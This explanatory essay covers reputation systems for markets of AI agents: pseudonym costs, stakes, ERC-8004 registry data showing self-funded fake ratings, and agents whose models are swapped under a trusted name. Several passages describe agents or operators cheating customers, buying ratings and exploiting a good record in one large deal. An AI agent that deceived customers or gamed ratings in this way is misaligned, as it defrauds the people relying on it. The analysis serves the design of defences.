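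Take the seller of company figures again, which earns 4 cents from an honest sale and 10 from cheating. Every buyer checks the record and refuses a known cheat, but trusts newcomers. The seller cheats in every round and returns in the next under a new name, which costs K cents. It earns 10 in the first round and 10 − K in every later one, so its expected total is

10 + δ(10 − K) + δ²(10 − K) + … = (10 − δK)/(1 − δ).

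An honest seller expects 4/(1 − δ). Honesty therefore pays when 4 ≥ 10 − δK, which means

δK ≥ 6.

If a new name is free, the left side is zero and the seller won't be honest however patient it is. At a δ of 0.9, the name must cost at least 6.7 cents, which is more than the profit from an honest sale. The seller could also cheat once and leave for good, so δ must still be at least 0.6.

Buyers can make a new identity costly without a fee by paying newcomers less. Suppose that δ is 0.9 and that buyers pay established sellers 10 cents but pay newcomers 3.3 cents for their first sale. A cheat that came back under a new name would give up 6.7 cents, which is just enough to deter it. Honest newcomers bear this cost too. They sell their first set of figures for 2.7 cents less than it cost to obtain, though they earn the money back on their second sale.

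### Why honest newcomers pay

Friedman and Resnick (2001) proved in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* that large markets with free names cannot avoid this loss. In their model, traders meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1. Each round, newcomers replace a fixed share of the traders. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but anyone can take a new name for free.

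When names are permanent, traders can cooperate with everybody except those who misbehaved in the previous round. But if new names are free, a cheat can avoid that punishment by returning as a newcomer. In Friedman and Resnick's solution, newcomers "pay their dues" by cooperating with established traders, even though established traders sometimes defect against them. Otherwise, traders in good standing cooperate.

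The table gives the results of the formulas for a large market with very few mistakes. When one trader in ten leaves each round, established traders must defect in 58% of their meetings with newcomers to deter cheating. A newcomer then earns slightly less than zero in its first round, while an established trader averages 1.06, a gap of 1.11. A trader that cheats gains 1 immediately, but it has a 90% chance of still being in the market next round, when it would earn 1.11 less as a newcomer. The expected loss is therefore about 1, which offsets the gain from cheating.

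| Traders replaced each round | Newcomer's first round | Established trader's average round | Share of possible gains lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.03 | 1.03 | 3% |
| 10% | −0.05 | 1.06 | 5% |
| 20% | −0.11 | 1.14 | 11% |

The total loss is modest when traders stay long, because each trader incurs a loss only once. It grows with turnover. This is a concern for agent markets, where many sellers seem to disappear within a month or two.

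A gentler rule would distrust newcomers only after a round in which somebody had cheated. This works if nobody ever makes a mistake, but in a large market someone makes one in almost every round, so newcomers would rarely be spared distrust. Friedman and Resnick showed that in markets that large, no other equilibrium does much better than dues either.

Traders developed similar customs without the theorem. When people traded cards for the game Magic online, the trader without an established reputation had to send cards first. On eBay, a seller might ship at once to an established buyer but wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear.

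An entry fee would let traders treat newcomers well, and it would waste nothing if the market returned the money to its members. But one fee is hard to set for sellers of different sizes. Suppose a seller's orders are a hundred times larger than orders for company figures. It gains $6 by cheating, so at a δ of 0.9 a name has to cost $6.67 to deter it. The seller of company figures can expect to earn only 40 cents in its lifetime and would stay out at that price. Friedman and Resnick conclude that the best fee often excludes some honest traders and still fails to deter the richest cheats.

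### When a good reputation becomes a temptation

A penalty that grows with the seller's business would avoid this problem. Losing a reputation is such a penalty, because a seller with a larger business has more to lose, although that seller can also steal more. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli model both effects in *Tempting the Agent*.

An agent's reputation in the model has a level, which measures how well customers have rated it, and a depth, which measures how much evidence supports that rating. Both range from 0 to 1, and together they determine how much business customers entrust to the agent. In the numerical examples, the volume of business is the square root of the product of level and depth, so an agent with a perfect rating and a depth of 0.04 attracts a fifth as much business as one with the same rating and a depth of 1.

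In each period the agent chooses whether to serve its customers honestly or cheat them. If it is honest, it earns a fee f on each unit of volume and pays for the quality it provides, and that quality improves its future rating. If it cheats, it seizes a share θ of the volume, pays a fixed cost κR to re-enter the market, and starts again with a poor, thin record.

In this example, an agent earns a fee of 0.1, could seize 0.5 and would pay 0.1 to re-enter. Reputations change so slowly that its volume stays constant, and an agent with a new name would get only 1% of the maximum volume. The table compares the agent's expected total from staying honest with its total from cheating once and restarting.

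| Volume | δ | Stays honest | Cheats and restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.41 |

At a δ of 0.7, the smaller agent stays honest and the larger one cheats, because more than tripling the volume adds 0.35 to the gain from cheating but only 0.23 to the value of honest service. At a δ of 0.9, the same growth adds 0.70 to the value of honesty, so a better reputation makes the agent more reliable. Growth favors honesty when δ is above 1 − f/θ, which is 0.8 here. For the seller of company figures, the same formula gives the familiar 1 − 4/10 = 0.6.

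Customers who rely only on ratings could therefore make a costly mistake. Below the dividing line, the agents with the best records have the most reason to cheat, and their past conduct would not reveal it.

Gatta and colleagues also compare a cheat that has to restart with one that keeps its name and some of its reputation. The second loses less by cheating, so forcing a restart generally makes cheating worthwhile in fewer situations. Discarding a name helps a cheat only if the old name has become worth less than a new one. The barter market's score moved slowly, so a cheat would have had little reason to discard its name after a first breach.

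### How large a stake is enough?

A stake in proportion to volume raises the cost of cheating for large and small agents alike. Suppose the agent has to stake a share of the volume it handles. While the money is locked up, each unit of it costs the agent a, for example in lost interest. Ignoring the future altogether, honest service pays at least as well as cheating at every level of reputation if the stake is no smaller than

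[θ − f − κR/v(1,1)]/(1 − a),

where v(1,1) is the volume of an agent with a perfect rating and a full record. With θ = 0.5, f = 0.1, κR = 0.1, v(1,1) = 1 and a = 0.05, this comes to (0.5 − 0.1 − 0.1)/0.95, or about 0.32. At that stake, a cheat keeps 0.5 − 0.32 − 0.1 = 0.08. An honest agent also keeps 0.08, which is its fee minus the cost of the locked-up money.

An agent that cares about its future needs a smaller stake. In the table's case, a stake of about 0.08 keeps even the largest agent honest when δ is 0.7, and that agent needs no stake when δ is 0.9. A platform that doesn't know how patient its agents are can therefore safely use the one-period formula as an upper bound on the stake required.

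Stakes that make the market safer also cost honest agents money. A stake of 0.32 costs them 0.016 per unit of volume, or 16% of their fee, compared with 4% for a stake of 0.08. If locking up money is expensive, a larger stake can slightly increase a well-reputed agent's temptation to cheat, because it makes honest work less profitable. In the slow-reputation case, this effect never turns an honest agent into a cheat as long as the stake costs less than the fee. Paying interest on the stake would reduce the problem.

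Stakes can also lower quality. Gatta and colleagues show that when the required stake rises, an agent that always stays honest puts no more effort into its work and may put in less, because each future customer is worth less to it. Effort tends to fall as an agent's rating approaches the top, where it has little left to gain, and to rise with the depth of its record. They recommend the smallest stake that still prevents cheating.

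In numerical solutions of the full model, larger stakes and more patience generally reduced the range of reputations at which cheating was profitable. The simple dividing line was accurate when reputations changed very slowly, but less so when they changed faster. With faster changes, the temptation to cheat also no longer rose or fell steadily with reputation. The model has one agent and honest customers, so nobody can buy a good rating.

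### Registries that agents use now

Developers have already built a public system of names and ratings for agents. *ERC-8004*, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain and compatible networks, defines three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a token that points to a file describing its services. The reputation registry stores feedback from customers. The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, for example by someone who repeats the task and loses a stake if the verdict is wrong.

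Two other protocols handle payment. Receipts from x402 can serve as evidence that a reviewer was a real customer. For larger jobs, *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), still a draft in November 2026, proposes a form of escrow. The client locks up the budget, the provider submits its work, and an evaluator either pays the provider or refunds the client. If nobody decides before a deadline, the client can reclaim the money. The client may act as its own evaluator, but then the provider has to trust it not to use the work and then reject it.

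In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined every registration and rating on three blockchains from the launch in early 2026 to 13 May. They found no working validation registry on any of them.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
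| Agents with any feedback | 5% | 5% | 56% |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers linked to others by funding | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback from anyone else | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Feedback is most common on Base, but this does not indicate an active market there. Base had nearly 29,000 rated agents and fewer than 8,000 agents with a valid file listing a service, so at least seven in ten rated agents had no such file. One reviewer on Base rated a single agent 1,181 times. On BNB Smart Chain, 76 reviewers wrote all 29,444 ratings, an average of 387 each.

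The software stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can send a little money to a new wallet and rate the agent from there. To find such wallets, Xiong and colleagues traced who had first funded each reviewer and grouped reviewers who shared a source. This method could also link strangers whose first funds came from the same exchange, so the percentages may be too high. But the wallets in the largest groups also rated one agent after another with the same scores and labels, which looks much more like a program than independent customers.

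Self-praise probably doesn't explain all of this. Where an agent also had ratings from unlinked reviewers, linked reviewers raised its score by a median of 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Owners who only wanted to promote their own agents would have raised scores on both chains. Some of the linked reviewers may have been automated rating services or accounts used to attack rivals.

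Between 98.7% and 100% of ratings included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, 93.8% of reviewers had never sent the kind of payment that x402 uses there. An earlier revision of the standard required an agent's permission before a customer could rate it, but Ethereum's own text included a warning that fake reviewers could still get through. The current version drops the requirement.

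The registry's basic score is a plain average, and a rating can be almost any number. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have brought its score to zero. Capping ratings at 100 helps only a little. An agent with ten ratings averaging 80 can reach 90 by adding ten perfect ones, which cost 2.7 cents in total at the median cost on Base of 0.27 cents each. That is well below the 6.7 cents that a new name would have to cost the seller of company figures at a δ of 0.9, so if buyers rely on this score, a cheat can avoid the dues by buying ratings.

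Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median instead of the average, limiting each reviewer's influence, and requiring proof of a payment or task. Proof of payment offers limited protection because a seller can pay itself and get a genuine receipt. Most of the x402 payments that Ling and colleagues studied were circular in this way. Fake sales become expensive only if the seller loses money on each one. If a platform took 5% of every payment, faking $10 in sales would cost the seller 50 cents.

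### One name, many agents

Even an honest record of an agent's conduct may not describe the agent now using its name. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026), in *Dissociative Identity*, argue that reputation cannot work for language-model agents as it does for people. A rating is attached to a name, a wallet or a web address, but an agent's conduct depends on its model, instructions, tools and memory, and the operator can replace any of these without changing the identifier.

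They describe three ways to exploit this. An operator can build a good record with one model and then switch to another. It can also abandon a bad record and start again with an identity reset. Or someone can copy a trusted agent's behaviour, modify the copy and benefit from its resemblance to the original. A change can also be innocent, as when a company updates the model behind its service. If operators replace the agents behind 5% of names each month, after a year 46% of records describe an agent that has since been replaced.

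An ERC-8004 identity can also change owners, because it is a token that its holder can transfer. Transfers can help keep traders honest. Friedman and Resnick mention a model by Tadelis in which traders stay honest until they leave because they can then sell their good name. With the first-sale discount and a δ of 0.9, an established name saves its next owner 6.7 cents. If a departing seller receives that sum one round after its last sale, it is worth 6 cents at the time of that last sale, exactly what cheating would have added. But the price doesn't keep cheats from buying the name, because it is worth the same 6.7 cents to a new owner that plans to cheat at once, since that owner can take 10 cents from its first buyer instead of 3.3.

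Hu and colleagues add that punishment teaches the agent nothing, because a model's weights stay fixed while it is in use and its operator can erase whatever it has noted about a penalty. Yang and colleagues' results give some support to this, since their merchants hardly reacted to a lost reputation without a reminder.

For most of today's markets, though, the argument proves less than Hu and colleagues claim. A bad record costs the operator money, and the operator chooses the model and writes its instructions. The threshold for δ applies to whoever collects the profits, whether or not the model can learn or suffer. Hu and colleagues accept that holding operators responsible works while they are identifiable, but expect it to fail as agents hire other agents through long chains or run without owners. Their objection is stronger against using reputation to predict behavior. A buyer that expects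 another good delivery after 500 good ones is assuming that nothing important has changed, and it usually can't check.

### Verified owners and task credentials

If each owner could have only one name in a market, no one could reset an identity and the threshold for δ would return to 0.6. Friedman and Resnick proposed "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers that achieve this without revealing who anyone is. In a paper version, a trader writes its new name on a sheet, seals it in an envelope with carbon paper and signs the outside. An intermediary checks that the trader has not applied before and signs the envelope, and the carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the sheet. The trader can then prove that the name is its only one, although the intermediary has never seen it. Encryption can do the same electronically. Traders without such a name could still take part, but others would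 have good reason to distrust them.

The first check is the weak point because an intermediary has to know that two applications come from the same person, and an owner could apply through friends or shell companies. Hu and colleagues discuss one possible legal owner, the "algorithmic corporation" proposed by Arbel and colleagues, which AI would run and humans would own. The corporation would hold the property and could be sued, so a victim could still claim against it after the agent changed its name.

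Many owners run more than one agent, and a market could give all of an owner's agents a single record. An owner with ten agents would then risk the income from all ten by letting one cheat, and δ would need to be only about 0.13 to prevent it. But if an owner planning to leave the market had all ten cheat in the same round, the gain would also be ten times larger, and the threshold would return to 0.6.

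A credential can cover a single task. For example, an independent checker could test whether an agent can retrieve the right share prices and publish the result in a validation registry. Such a credential helps a newcomer with no customers yet, and it could be tied to the agent's current model and instructions instead of its name. Hu and colleagues go further and favour cryptographic proof of what an agent is running and a new evaluation after every change.

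It is hard to decide how much an agent must change before its record is reset. An agent's memory changes with every deal, so counting those changes would reset the record constantly, but ignoring them would miss some ways to alter the agent's conduct. A strict rule would also penalize upgrades. If an agent had to sell at the newcomer's price again after each new model, every upgrade would cost the seller of company figures 6.7 cents, and some operators would keep an outdated model to protect their record. A credential also shows only what an agent could do under test, so a seller that can retrieve the figures can still take the money and send nothing.

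### Limits that rise with the record

Buyers can limit the size of the orders they place with a newcomer instead of paying it less. Crapis and colleagues' escrow system supports this kind of policy by letting a client attach software that rejects providers below a certain reputation or requires extra safeguards from them.

Suppose the seller of company figures takes orders of any size up to 10 cents, its costs and profits shrink in proportion, and new names are free. A seller that cheats goes back to the lowest limit on order size. With a δ of 0.9, the limit can be at most 3.3 cents for the first order, then 5.6, 7.0, 8.0 and 8.7 cents for the next four, approaching 10. If the limit rose any faster, the seller would gain by cheating and starting again under a new name.

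An honest newcomer gives up 6.7 cents in discounted profit while its orders are limited, the same as with a price discount on its first sale. But buyers also lose 8.3 cents under the limits, because they wanted larger orders, whereas with a price discount they receive what the newcomer gives up. Friedman and Resnick reach a similar conclusion for their market, where starting small wastes more than dues paid to established traders. Limits are still attractive in practice because no newcomer has to sell below cost.

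Hu and colleagues warn that an agent can complete many tiny deals within hours and then exploit its record in one large deal. A limit on order size that rises with the number of past sales would reward this, while one that rises with their value would at least keep the next order in proportion to what the agent has already delivered. Neither limit works if the agent builds its record by selling to wallets it controls.

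A limit on each name also doesn't limit the number of names. An owner with a thousand new names could cheat on a thousand first orders of 3.3 cents and collect $33 in a round. *AgentValve* (2026) proposes to limit the whole group instead, using a network in which agents state how much trust they extend to one another. If three honest agents each extend 20 cents to a group of names, the group can draw on 60 cents in total, whether it contains one name or a thousand, and however highly its members rate each other. But an honest newcomer that nobody knows yet can't draw on anything.
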